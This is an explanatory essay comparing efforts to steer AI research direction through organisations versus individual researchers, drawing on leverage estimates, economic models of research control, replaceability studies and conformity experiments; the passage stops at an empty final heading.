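# Influencing the direction of AI progress through research groups or through individual researchers

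## What the question asks and how AI research is organised

The direction of AI research depends on researchers and on the organisations that employ and fund them. People or groups who want to change that direction, such as a worried engineer or a foundation that would like more safety research, can try to change an organisation through its leaders, rules or budget. They can also try to influence what individual researchers believe, which projects they take on and whom they work for. The question is which approach achieves more for the same effort.

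Research direction means which problems, methods and safety measures receive effort, as distinct from how fast the work goes. A company that moves fifty people from making models larger to studying how existing models reach their answers has changed direction, though everyone may be working as fast as before. In practice, direction and speed often change together. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log what they use their processors for, disclose the share that goes to each use, and shift some computing power away from research on new capabilities. In their hypothetical example, that research falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's computing power, which would both redirect the company and slow it down.

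A research group is an organisation that does AI research under common management, from a university laboratory of six people to a company of several thousand. An individual researcher is a person who does the research, considered apart from any authority over other people's work. The distinction matters because some researchers also have that authority. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, helps decide what hundreds of colleagues work on. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) also writes as a researcher, describing a night at the office in 2023 spent taking in the first convincing results on "reasoning" models (models that work through a problem in steps) and wondering how to alert people to what they meant. Persuading someone in his position might also change a company's plans. If the effect comes through the power to assign other people's work, it makes sense to count it as influence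 on the research group.

Leverage is the lasting change in research direction per unit of effort spent on influence. A rough way to take it apart is:

leverage = p × n × (1 − r) × t ÷ E

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, n the number of researchers whose work changes, t the number of years the change lasts, and E the effort. Replaceability, r, is the degree to which others would do the same work if one person or group stopped. If a researcher quits a project in protest and the employer hires a replacement within a month, r is close to 1 and quitting has changed almost nothing.

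The comparison is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a week spent on one researcher has a one-in-ten chance of redirecting that person for four years, and r is one half. That is worth 0.2 researcher-years per week of effort. Suppose fifty weeks spent on a company have a one-in-twenty chance of redirecting a hundred people for two years, with the same r. That is worth 0.1 per week, half as much. If the company's new policy lasts four years instead of two, the two routes are equal. If, in addition, the lone researcher publishes something that leads three others to switch, the individual route is worth four times as much. Neither change is far-fetched, so an argument that settles only one of the quantities can't show which route is better.

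### Four routes

One can influence individual researchers through persuasion, which changes their minds about an idea, or through placement, which changes where they work. Placement has a downside, because it takes researchers away from other institutions. Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that as AI companies draw professors and students out of universities, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

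Pressure on an organisation comes through its leaders or from outside, from investors, customers, courts, legislators or the public. It can move many people at once, but its effect depends on who is in charge. Demis Hassabis, for years the head of Google DeepMind, stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 amid a restructuring. The restructuring followed model delays and several prominent departures, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Anyone who had spent those years building influence with Hassabis would then have had to ask how much influence they still had over the organisation.

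Another route is staff action, in which employees change their own organisation. They can leave (exit) or object from within (voice), and the threat of leaving tends to give their objections more weight. Staff action involves influence through both individuals and groups. An outsider who talks to engineers one at a time is influencing individuals, but if those engineers then sign a letter together and management gives way, the organisation has changed. Crediting the result only to individuals or only to groups would make the answer depend on how the case was classified.

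This affects how to read the best-known case for working through individual researchers. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 opinion piece by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, urges people to pay less attention to chief executives and more to the staff who build the models, because such staff are scarce and their employers fear losing them. Yet nearly all its proposals are collective. Staff could lobby for a board seat, form works councils, and insist together on how the company tests its models. The piece therefore offers little support for the idea that one persuaded researcher can do much alone.

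Staff at the frontier companies have since become more assertive. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that OpenAI employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, though a company spokesperson mainly credited what OpenAI was seeing in its own technology. The employees describe a change in the company's politics, which leaves open whether its research also changed.

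### Who does the research, and who decides

Frontier companies, led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. According to MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, industry increasingly dominates the computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers that large-scale work needs. Universities train most of the researchers and give them more freedom to choose their topics, but cannot pay for the largest training runs. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release open-weight models, which anyone can run or modify after downloading their numerical parameters. Independent researchers work in non-profit institutes, in volunteer collectives or on their own. Because research is spread across all these groups, pressure on any single company can achieve only a limited amount, since a rule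 that OpenAI adopts, for example, does not bind developers in China.

Influence inside an organisation depends on control rights, the power to decide what a researcher works on. Professors hold most of these rights in universities, and employers hold most of them in companies. Companies exercise them largely by rationing the computing power that modern AI experiments need.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, described the procedure in *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a podcast interview. Every one to two months Chen and Pachocki go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. The research staff of about 500 learn the priorities from the ranking and from how much computing power each project then gets. Chen says the hardest decisions are about projects that the company cannot fund for now. Staff try to get around the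 system by making private deals for processors.

Three hundred projects among five hundred people is fewer than two people per project, if nobody works on more than one. That suggests that ideas start with individuals and small teams, and that two people at the top decide which ones grow. Researchers also have room to explore, since Chen said that exploratory research takes more computing power than training the final models does. Chen said OpenAI's bet on reasoning models was "very unpopular" when the company made it, more than two years before the interview. Researchers had to produce the results and leaders had to keep funding the work, so it is hard to divide the credit or say whose contribution was more replaceable.

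Individuals have less influence over whether a model is released. Despite its faith in staff, the Brookings piece concedes that perhaps no single employee could stop the release of a model they thought too risky, because leaders control budgets of hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and that those who resign are replaced by others, "often with similar ideas".

By late 2026 companies had begun to specify that humans make the decisions in AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and choose whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. It also announced an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that companies disclose how far humans still make these decisions. It suggests measuring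 how much research work is automated and how much computing power AI agents may spend on experiments of their own choosing without human approval. If agents come to control a large amount of computing power in this way, persuading a human researcher will redirect a smaller share of the work.

### Does open publication favour individuals?

A preprint is a research paper that its authors post publicly before peer review or without it. Most machine-learning preprints go to arXiv, a free online archive, where researchers read them without waiting for a journal or conference to approve them. Companies and independent researchers also announce results on blogs.

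This is the usual reason for trying to influence individual researchers. A researcher who finds a better method and posts it doesn't need to persuade a chief executive, because any laboratory can read the paper the same day. In the formula above, n might run into the thousands even though only one person had to be persuaded.

Openness favours good ideas over positions of authority, whether the ideas come from individuals or companies, since companies can post papers too. It may also make researchers more replaceable. When everyone reads the same preprints, several teams may be close to the same result, and whoever gets there first may have brought it forward by a few months. Reading a paper is nearly free, and companies will adopt a technique that makes training cheaper without needing to be persuaded. But a safety measure that makes a model slower or more expensive has to compete with other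 projects for priority at each company separately.

The companies have also grown more secretive. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, they tightened limits on what staff could publish from around 2022, and communications teams worried about alarming the public or helping a competitor can get in the way of even careful researchers. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, date the shift earlier, to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. OpenAI offered it as a paid online service and did not release the weights. They treat that decision as a "leverage node", a small choice with large effects later on. In response, EleutherAI, an open collective, set out to build and publish a comparable model, which partly restored the access that individuals had relied on.

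### Does thinking alike favour groups?

Groupthink is poor group judgement that arises when members value agreement over examining alternatives. If AI companies suffer from it, colleagues will discount the objections of a lone researcher who has changed their mind. The researcher's project will lose priority, and eventually the researcher will leave or stop objecting. When a whole group changes its mind, its members act together, and new recruits adopt the new view as earlier recruits adopted the old one. This reasoning favours trying to influence groups rather than individuals.

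But the same habit makes the group harder to convert, so it lowers p while raising n and t, and the net effect could be positive or negative. Experiments on conformity give some idea of how large these effects are.

Researchers may also think alike across companies. Fletcher and Khan suggest that because a few laboratories hire from the same small pool, they develop similar habits, which lead to similar model designs, similar stories about safety and a bias towards small, predictable gains. They do not test this hypothesis, and laboratories could also become alike by reading the same papers and competing on the same benchmarks. If shared hiring is the cause, placing researchers looks better than it otherwise would, because a researcher who changes employer takes their habits with them.

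Apparent agreement can also be pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what most other members believe. If most researchers at a company worry privately but each assumes the others do not, the company will look united until someone finds out how many are worried. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The statement also showed signatories how many of their colleagues agreed. Where researchers stay silent because of this kind of ignorance, a modest effort to make opinions visible could move a group that one-to-one argument would not.

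### The nearest evidence

No study appears to directly compare influencing AI progress through research groups with doing so through individual researchers. For *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025) sent questionnaires to twelve decision-makers, including a senator and a rabbi, and found that most felt able to change their institutions. This is weak evidence of their actual influence, because the sample was small and the finding reflects only how they saw their own power.

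Research on patents comes closer, because inventors change employers and researchers can then see whether their output changes too. Liu, Mao and Tian (2023), in *The role of human capital*, used records of 204,678 inventors at 5,722 US-listed firms from 1970 to 2003. About 16 per cent of the inventors moved at least once. The study modelled each inventor's output as the sum of a fixed inventor effect, a fixed firm effect and controls such as firm size and past record. Inventor effects explained six to eight times as much of the variation in patent counts and citations as firm effects did. *Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?* (Bhaskarabhatla, Cabral and colleagues, 2021) had put the ratio for inventor output at five to ten.

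Output, however, is closer to a measure of speed than of direction. Liu and colleagues also measured strategy, meaning whether an inventor's patents built on existing knowledge or ventured outside it, and found that inventors and firms mattered about equally. This result is more relevant but less reliable, because the measure of existing knowledge draws on the firm's own earlier patents, which may inflate the firm's apparent influence.

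A third analysis of US patents, covering 1980 to 2022, separates business units from their parent corporation. *Unlocking the power of innovation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, finds that business units explain 32.6 per cent of the variation in innovation performance on average, star inventors 11.5 per cent and the parent corporation 5.5 per cent. Star inventors are the only individuals it measures separately, so a unit's share probably includes the talent of everyone else who works in it. This may be why the result appears to contradict the other two studies. If the 32.6 per cent figure holds up, the group worth influencing may be the team or division, well below the chief executive.

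All of these figures describe what makes a difference as things stand, but leverage also depends on what can be changed. Height, for example, explains a good deal about who succeeds at basketball, but a coach can't change a player's height. Liu and colleagues do have one result about the effect of a change. At different dates, courts in some US states adopted a doctrine that makes it harder for employees who know trade secrets to join another firm. Where that happened, the firm's weight in strategy rose relative to the inventor's, while the balance for output stayed the same. Inventors who could less easily leave seem to have lost some of their say over what to explore but kept their skill at inventing.

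## Economic models of who decides what is researched

The court rulings on trade secrets showed that control over research can pass from inventors to their employers. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) treats this control as something a scientist can sell. In its model, scientists accept lower pay at a university to keep control of their work, which a firm would pay them more to give up.

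### Selling control

In their model, a research programme has a series of stages. It yields a product worth V if every stage succeeds, and nothing otherwise. At each stage a scientist can do practical work, which has a chance q of completing the stage, or pursue some other interest, which does nothing for the programme. Scientists learn which they prefer only after seeing the previous stage's results. With probability α they prefer the practical work. If they don't, doing it anyway costs them the equivalent of z in money.

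A university leaves the choice to the scientist, so it has to pay only R, what the scientist could earn in another profession. But the scientist then does practical work only with probability α, so the last stage is worth αqV − R.

A firm can't credibly promise the same freedom. Once the scientist has joined, the firm earns more by insisting on practical work, and it can enforce this, for example, by buying laboratory equipment that suits nothing else. Scientists expect this and ask for R + (1 − α)z, so the last stage is worth qV − R − (1 − α)z to the firm.

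R appears on both sides and drops out. The firm does better when (1 − α)qV > (1 − α)z, or more simply when

qV > z

Directing scientists is worthwhile when the expected payoff from practical work outweighs the scientists' dislike of doing it. The same condition applies to an earlier stage, except that V is replaced by the value of having completed that stage, which is smaller because later stages may fail and will cost money. Universities should therefore handle the early stages and firms the late ones, and this order should never be reversed.

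Aghion and colleagues give the example of a drug that will be worth $10 billion after ten successful stages. At the last stage, salaries are trivial beside the payoff, and the priority is for everyone to work on the drug. After the first stage, there may be only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the other nine succeed, so finishing the first stage is worth about $10 million. At that point, whether a scientist costs $200,000 or $100,000 a year matters a good deal.

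The larger V is, the earlier research moves from universities to firms. If investors expect enormous profits from advanced AI, that could explain why companies such as OpenAI do so much exploratory research themselves, whereas in the drug example universities would do it.

An extension of the model addresses the direction of research by letting the scientist's other interests sometimes lead to entirely new lines of research. A firm still forbids these because they are too far from any payoff to cover its higher wages. The model therefore predicts that an idea will lead to more varied research if it stays in a university. As evidence, Aghion and colleagues cite a study of 49 firms backed by venture capital, only one of which changed its core business, though they acknowledge that this is not a sharp test. Their assumption about pay has better support. When new biology PhDs had several job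 offers, the jobs with scientific freedom paid roughly 20 to 30 per cent less.

### What this implies for persuasion

If someone convinces a university scientist that a different line of research matters more, the work changes, because it follows the scientist's preferences. In the simplest model of a firm, a scientist who is convinced of the same thing keeps doing the same work but enjoys it less.

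Real firms are looser than that. Google and 3M, the paper notes, apparently let certain employees spend a day a week on their own research. Aghion and colleagues allow for this by separating formal authority from real authority. The employer always has the right to give orders, but it can use that right well only if it knows enough about the project to tell which strategy is better. Finding out takes effort. The employer ends up informed with probability

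λ = (1 − α)qV ÷ θ

where θ measures how costly it is to find out, and V is again the value of completing the stage. Supervision tightens as a project approaches its payoff. If the aim is to change what a company's employee works on, the time to talk to them is early in a project.

The equation also implies, though the paper does not draw this conclusion, that persuading more employees to prefer other work can reduce how much of it they do. Employees pursue other interests only when they prefer to and the employer is uninformed, which happens with probability (1 − α)(1 − λ). If qV ÷ θ equals 1 and employees prefer other work half the time, the employer is informed half the time, and 25 per cent of the work goes elsewhere. If a campaign raises that preference to 80 per cent, the employer has more to gain from checking, so it is informed 80 per cent of the time, and only 16 per cent of the work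 goes elsewhere. The point at which persuasion becomes counterproductive depends on what the model assumes about the effort supervision takes, and one employee who quietly changed their mind probably wouldn't provoke any response. But an employer that sees its staff moving away from its plans has a reason to watch them more closely.

Persuasion can also affect the direction of research by raising the wages a firm must pay. With R at $100,000, z at $200,000 and α at one half, the strict firm pays each scientist $200,000. If scientists come to dislike its work more often and α falls to one quarter, it pays $250,000. The extra $50,000 per scientist could end a project in its early stages, but would matter little to a firm one step away from a $10 billion payoff.

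Persuading an employer can redirect all its researchers at once, but the employer in the model cares only about money. It would lose qV by abandoning the practical work, while a scientist loses at most z by doing disagreeable work. Firms run exactly those stages where qV is larger than z, so wherever a firm is in charge, it has more at stake in the choice of direction than its scientists do. Such an employer could be moved by customers willing to pay for safer models or by a large enough fine, but not by a moral argument. The model leaves out the convictions of real companies' founders, so it probably understates what argument can do.

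Influencing university researchers looks cheap by comparison. In another extension of the model, some scientists only mildly dislike the practical work, and a small prize is enough to persuade them to do it. Using prizes to persuade the more reluctant scientists as well costs more than hiring them in a firm. By the same logic, a foundation could get a fair amount of additional safety research by offering modest grants to academics who were already nearly willing to do it.

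AI research depends on computing power, so whoever supplies the processors has a say in what professors study. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) used 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences to compare AI conferences with others before and after 2012, when an image recognition contest showed how much graphics processors could do. After 2012, large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than they otherwise would have, while universities ranked between 201st and 300th in the world published 14 fewer. The study attributes part of this gap to unequal access to computing power.

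### Exit and voice

Employees who disagree with their employer can quietly follow their own interests, but they can also leave or object. The economist Albert Hirschman called these last two options exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which also covers customers and citizens. Exit is simple, but managers have to guess why people left. Voice gives managers the reason, but it takes effort and can fail. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and, in Hirschman's account, more likely to speak up first.

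Exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they would have been the most persistent critics. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though its customers could send goods by lorry. The most demanding customers switched, and public money covered the losses, so the managers had little reason to improve the service.

The same could happen at an AI company. If its most safety-minded researchers resign, fewer people remain to object, and applicants who know about the dispute and apply anyway probably mind less. In the wage model, the people with the highest z have left, and the company can staff the disputed work more cheaply.

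Threatening to leave gives a researcher more bargaining power the harder it would be for the employer to carry on without them. Aghion and colleagues assume an unlimited supply of scientists, so in their model the threat gives no bargaining power. This assumption fits some AI researchers poorly, because they are scarce and highly paid.

### Would someone else have done it?

The sociologist Robert Merton studied replaceability through "multiples", his term for discoveries that several scientists make independently. For example, Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both proposed natural selection. By 1922 two other sociologists had listed about 150 cases. According to the blog essay *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton proposed in 1961 that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that appear to have only one discoverer.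 If so, persuading a scientist to drop a problem only leaves it for someone else to solve.

But Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, gave reasons to qualify this. Historians know who made a discovery but rarely know how many others tried and failed. If funders supported only one team to avoid duplicating work, the discovery might not happen for a long time. A discovery can also go unnoticed until somebody makes it again, so the second discoverer may be the one who matters. Merton thought that others would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but he described one genius as equivalent to "a considerable array of other scientists".

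Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure how often researchers independently make the same discovery, which a list of famous cases can't show. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 per cent said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, but the estimated chance for any given project was only about 2.5 per cent. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses a database in which structural biologists deposit their findings before publication, so it includes finished work even if a rival published first. For 3,279 of the 67,297 projects (5 per cent), another team had independently finished the same structure.

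Clancy estimates a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody publishes an abandoned idea within twenty years, based on a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publication each year. This assumes that the annual chance stays constant and is the same for all ideas, but ideas differ. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, and much less common for the rest.

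The Cold War kept Soviet and American mathematicians apart for decades, which allows a rough check on whether one group would have done the other's work. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years, and had asked everyone in the United States who might know the answer, before he found that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems. The United States had many capable mathematicians, but they had not done the equivalent work.

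None of these figures comes from AI. Replacement is probably much faster than in structural biology in the crowded parts of the field, where many teams compete for the same benchmark scores with similar methods. It may be slower in neglected areas. The effect of influencing a researcher therefore depends on whether they are asked to stop something or to start something. If a researcher stops working on making models cheaper to train, hundreds of others will continue, but one who takes up a safety problem that only five people in the world work on increases the effort by a fifth, and probably nobody else was about to do so.

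Companies are replaceable too. If one company delays a model because of the risks, its customers can buy from a rival, and investors and researchers who wanted a faster schedule can move to one. The delay then changes who builds the model but may have little effect on when it is built. The size of that effect depends on how far ahead the company was and whether its rivals follow its example. Here too, rivals are less likely to offset a decision to start work than a decision to stop it. When a company sets up a large team to study how models reach their answers, its rivals gain no particular reason to do less of that work, although some may wait and read the results.

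### Putting numbers on it

The earlier formula for leverage counted researchers. To compare a person with a company, it is easier to count shares of a research direction:

leverage = p × s × k × d ÷ c

The new term, s, is the share of the direction that the target controls. The other terms match the earlier formula: k is 1 − r, the fraction of the effect left after replacement; d is the number of years the effect lasts; and c is the work required, here measured in weeks. This formula is a home-made way to keep track of assumptions, not an established economic model, and all the inputs below are invented.

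| Case | p | s | k | d | c | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.3 | 3 | 1 | 0.00036 |
| An organisation | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 50 | 0.00015 |
| The organisation, at a lower cost | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10 | 0.00075 |
| The researcher, more easily replaced | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 0.00012 |

The researcher is one of 500 people working in a direction, and the organisation controls a fifth of it. In the first two rows, the researcher is more than twice as good a target, mainly because persuading them takes only a week of conversation. But if persuading the organisation takes ten weeks instead of fifty, perhaps because the persuader already knows its research director, the organisation is the better target. The switch happens at about 21 weeks. The organisation is also the better target if colleagues quickly take over what the researcher gave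 up. With everything else as in the first two rows, that switch happens once k drops below 0.125.

Nobody knows these inputs to within a factor of two. Errors in all five could compound to a factor of 32 in either direction, so a twofold or threefold difference between the routes means very little. The table is more useful for showing which facts would settle a particular case.

If a persuaded researcher openly publishes a method that changes what 5 per cent of the field does, s rises from 0.002 to about 0.05 and the researcher's leverage goes up about 25-fold. Most researchers never publish such a method, though. If one in a hundred does, the average s rises only to about 0.0025, which barely changes the comparison. If one in ten does, the average s rises to 0.007 and the average leverage to 0.00126, well above that of even the cheaper organisation. The case for individuals therefore depends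 heavily on predicting who will have the influential idea.

### A few people or a few companies

*Reshaping the AI Industry*, a 2022 post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, relies on this kind of inequality. It argues that the best researchers are orders of magnitude more productive than the median one, that a few corporations fund most of the progress, and that a few companies and states control most of the computing power. It concludes that slowing AI down would require persuading "just a few people". The post favours targeting particular researchers and the leaders of DeepMind and OpenAI over broad appeals to the industry, partly because it is easier to tell whether a narrow effort has worked.

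Unequal productivity is a reason to look for exceptional individuals, who have a large s and, if Merton was right about genius, a large k. Concentrated money and computing power are a reason to approach whoever controls the budget, because a chief executive with no research talent can redirect a thousand people, while a brilliant researcher without processors may be able to do little. The post reasonably treats both as reasons to persuade a small number of people, but it doesn't say whom to approach first.

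The post argues that persuasion should aim to change the industry's incentives and habits, and that converting individual researchers is one way to do this. It argues that moving a few researchers, or even many, into safety work would not be enough, because the rest of the industry would carry on. In one of its examples, a safety technique works but adds 10 per cent to the computing power needed for training, and the post doubts that every company would adopt it.

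The post also acknowledges that success with leading researchers may not last. Most of the top people in an older, rule-based approach to AI lost their positions when machine learning took over, and the same could happen to today's leaders. The post predicts that their views will have spread through the field by then, and d in the formula would be long only if they had.

Several readers disagreed with parts of the argument. One applied replaceability to the whole industry, arguing that even if every AI company took the risks seriously, computing would keep getting cheaper and known methods would keep accumulating until someone outside the industry built a dangerous system. Winning over the companies would delay this but leave the technical problem unsolved. This limits d for the organisational route, though the delay may be what safety researchers need.

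One reader also objected that doctoral students, who do much of academic research, need a paper at a leading conference within two or three years, and that safety topics rarely offered a quick enough route to one. A student could agree with every argument for safety work and still sensibly choose something else. Another reader said that most people already in the industry would likewise not change careers merely because they accepted that the risks deserved more work. If these readers are right, persuading students achieves little until a supervisor, conference or funder changes what they need to graduate.

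*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a February 2025 post, claims that nearly all machine-learning researchers who care about whether AI poses an existential risk have made up their minds, and that advocates should turn to the general public. The first reply disagrees, saying that researchers revise their views all the time and will have better evidence as AI systems come to resemble the ones people worry about. The post offers no data on researchers' opinions. If it is right, the probability of success (p) for the individual route is close to zero, and the low effort of talking to researchers can't make up for that.

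## Experiments on conformity and groupthink

Researchers who change their minds still have to work with colleagues who haven't. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how much this matters. Groupthink, the most famous theory from this work, is among the least well supported.

### Janis's theory

The psychologist Irving Janis proposed the theory of groupthink in 1971, after studying how President Kennedy and his able advisers approved the disastrous Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. In *Groupthink*, Janis argues that a group's cohesion, or closeness, is the main cause of such failures but not enough by itself. *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022), a critical review of the theory, lists the other causes: isolation from outsiders, a leader who isn't impartial, a lack of methodical procedures, members with similar backgrounds and views, and stress.

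Janis described eight symptoms of groupthink. Members believe the group can't fail, explain away warnings, take its morality for granted and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They press doubters to agree, keep their own doubts quiet and mistake other people's silence for agreement. Some become "mindguards", who shield the leader from unwelcome information. Before the Bay of Pigs, for example, the historian Arthur Schlesinger objected to the plan in a memorandum but said little at the meetings. Robert Kennedy took him aside at a birthday party and told him the president had decided and he should stop pushing.

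An AI company with a close-knit staff, a forceful founder and rivals a few months behind seems to fit this description, but so do many other organisations, including successful ones. Aldag complains that people diagnose groupthink after almost any bad decision, whereas Janis required nearly all the symptoms and causes to be present, and meant the theory for decisions made under severe stress.

The theory has also done poorly in tests. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed eleven laboratory studies along with analyses of historical cases and found little support for the idea that cohesion causes groupthink. In one of the experiments, members of less cohesive groups censored themselves more. A comparison of ten historical decisions linked groupthink to faults in a group's structure and procedures but only weakly to cohesion or stress. Aldag reports that a 2000 study tested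 23 of the theory's predictions and supported two, while seven other results were statistically significant in the opposite direction.

Esser is less critical of the theory than Aldag, and points out that the experiments may not have created real cohesion. Some only told strangers that their personalities were compatible, which is very different from having built a company together for three years. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, also notes that experimenters have adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables. The full theory could still be partly right, but the evidence doesn't justify assuming that an AI company makes poor decisions because its staff get along.

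There is much better evidence that the leader's behaviour matters. In several of the experiments Esser reviewed, groups whose leaders pushed a solution discussed fewer options or used less of the available information. In one, groups whose leaders stated a preference early tended to adopt it, but their members privately agreed with the group's decision less than members of other groups did. Procedure seems to matter too. The jury in the drug-trafficking trial of the carmaker John DeLorean had most of the supposed causes of groupthink but none of the symptoms, which the researchers who studied it attributed to the jury's methodical way of working.

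### What one ally does

Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity have held up better. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes seating a student with six to eight others and asking each to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The others were working with the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People judging such lines by themselves make mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. Asch's 123 students gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8 per cent of the time, though about a quarter of them never did.

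Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment with 210 people in Bern and found an error rate of 33 per cent, or 25 per cent when they paid for correct answers. They also asked about political issues, such as whether trade unions should have more power, and found that people went along with the group 38 per cent of the time. So the effect extends beyond American students in the 1950s and questions about lines. But most answers in these experiments were independent, and *Manufacturing Pessimism* argues that psychologists underplay this.

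Asch's variations are more useful here than his main result. A single opponent hardly affected people's answers. Two opponents raised the error rate to 13.6 per cent and three to 31.8 per cent, but larger majorities added little. If one other person in the room gave correct answers, errors fell to a quarter of their usual level. Even a dissenter whose answers were more wrong than the majority's brought errors down to 9 per cent. People seem to have erred less because the group was no longer unanimous, whether or not the dissenter was right.

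When the ally joined the majority after six rounds, the student's errors rose to about the level of someone who had never had an ally. Errors rose less when the ally left for an appointment with the dean. If AI companies work the same way, colleagues keep some of their confidence when a safety researcher resigns, but lose it when the researcher stays and publicly comes to support the company's plan.

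Asch's students could see the right answer and only had to say it, so the experiments apply best to employees who already have doubts. An ally may get those employees to speak. The experiments couldn't show whether speaking up persuades the majority, because the majority was following a script. Judging AI risk is also much harder than judging the length of a line. Franzen and Mader cite a small experiment in which rewards for accuracy reduced conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. People who badly want to be right about something difficult may sensibly give more weight to what their colleagues think.

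### Facts that only one person knows

Groups can also go wrong when nobody is afraid to speak. Suppose three managers are choosing between projects A and B. All three know the same three points in favour of B and the same one in favour of A, and each knows another point in favour of A that the others don't. Together they have four points for A and three for B, but each manager alone has two for A and three for B. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because no member can see by themselves that A is better.

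Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of students to choose a candidate for student president. When every member had all the information, 83 per cent of the groups chose the best candidate. When the experimenters divided the information so that no member could tell from their own share who was best, 18 per cent did. Discussion could have corrected the members' first impressions, but they mostly talked about information they all had already. In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind and found that groups with information divided this way, called a hidden profile, were eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups with full information.

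Rewards don't fix this. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) paid groups for choosing the best option, and the groups still found it less often than they would have by guessing. Forgetting may be part of the reason. If one of the three managers forgets a point in favour of B that they all knew, the other two can still raise it, but if a manager forgets a point that only they knew, the group loses it.

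It does help if members think the question has a provable answer. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* had groups of students discuss a murder mystery, after telling some groups that they had enough evidence to identify the culprit and others that they didn't. When the crucial clues were scattered among members, the groups told they had enough evidence were better at finding the culprit. Early disagreement helps too. In *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues had groups of three choose a professor. The groups considered more of the scattered information if one member started out preferring a different candidate.

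Groups often can't prove the answer to a disputed question about AI safety, such as whether a future model will deceive its developers. The relevant facts may also be spread between the people who train the model, those who test it and those who read users' complaints. A person who knows one of these facts can add something that a persuasive outsider can't, but only if the group discusses it.

### How a minority wins

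Serge Moscovici and colleagues reversed Asch's design in 1969 by placing two confederates in groups of six. They showed the groups 36 blue slides. When the confederates called every slide green, the other four members answered green 8.4 per cent of the time. When the confederates called only two thirds of the slides green, the figure fell to 1.25 per cent, not far above the 0.25 per cent in groups without confederates.

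Consistency clearly mattered, but the consistent pair, who made up a third of the group and gave the same answer 36 times, still failed to sway the others more than nine times out of ten. There was some sign of a larger private effect. In a later test, people who had heard the consistent pair were more inclined to call ambiguous blue-green colours green, especially if they had not gone along with the pair in public. A minority may therefore have more influence than people's public answers show.

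*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which minorities did win over the majority. The researchers put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round they paired members at random, showed both the same picture of a face and asked each to type a name for it. A pair earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used the same alternative name.

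In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, an average of only 6 per cent of the other members ended up using the new name. In the five groups where they made up 25 to 31 per cent, at least 72 per cent of the other members did. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent of its group and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent, which puts the threshold in a group of 24 between five and six people. In one comparison, a single additional confederate was enough to turn failure into success.

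The two experiments differ in what members stood to gain. Nobody in Moscovici's groups benefited from calling a blue slide green, while Centola's participants lost money whenever they met a confederate and used the old name. Once they met enough confederates, they could earn more by switching to the new name. The 25 per cent figure depends on this incentive and on how many past rounds people take into account, and Centola and colleagues warn that it isn't universal.

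Some of what AI researchers do resembles the naming game. A team's norms about which tests to run before sharing a result, or whether a topic is respectable, persist partly because it is awkward to be the only one who does otherwise, and a committed quarter of the team might change them. The division of computing power is different, because a manager can overrule researchers however many of them agree, and the participants in these experiments had no manager.

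### When a whole field agrees too soon

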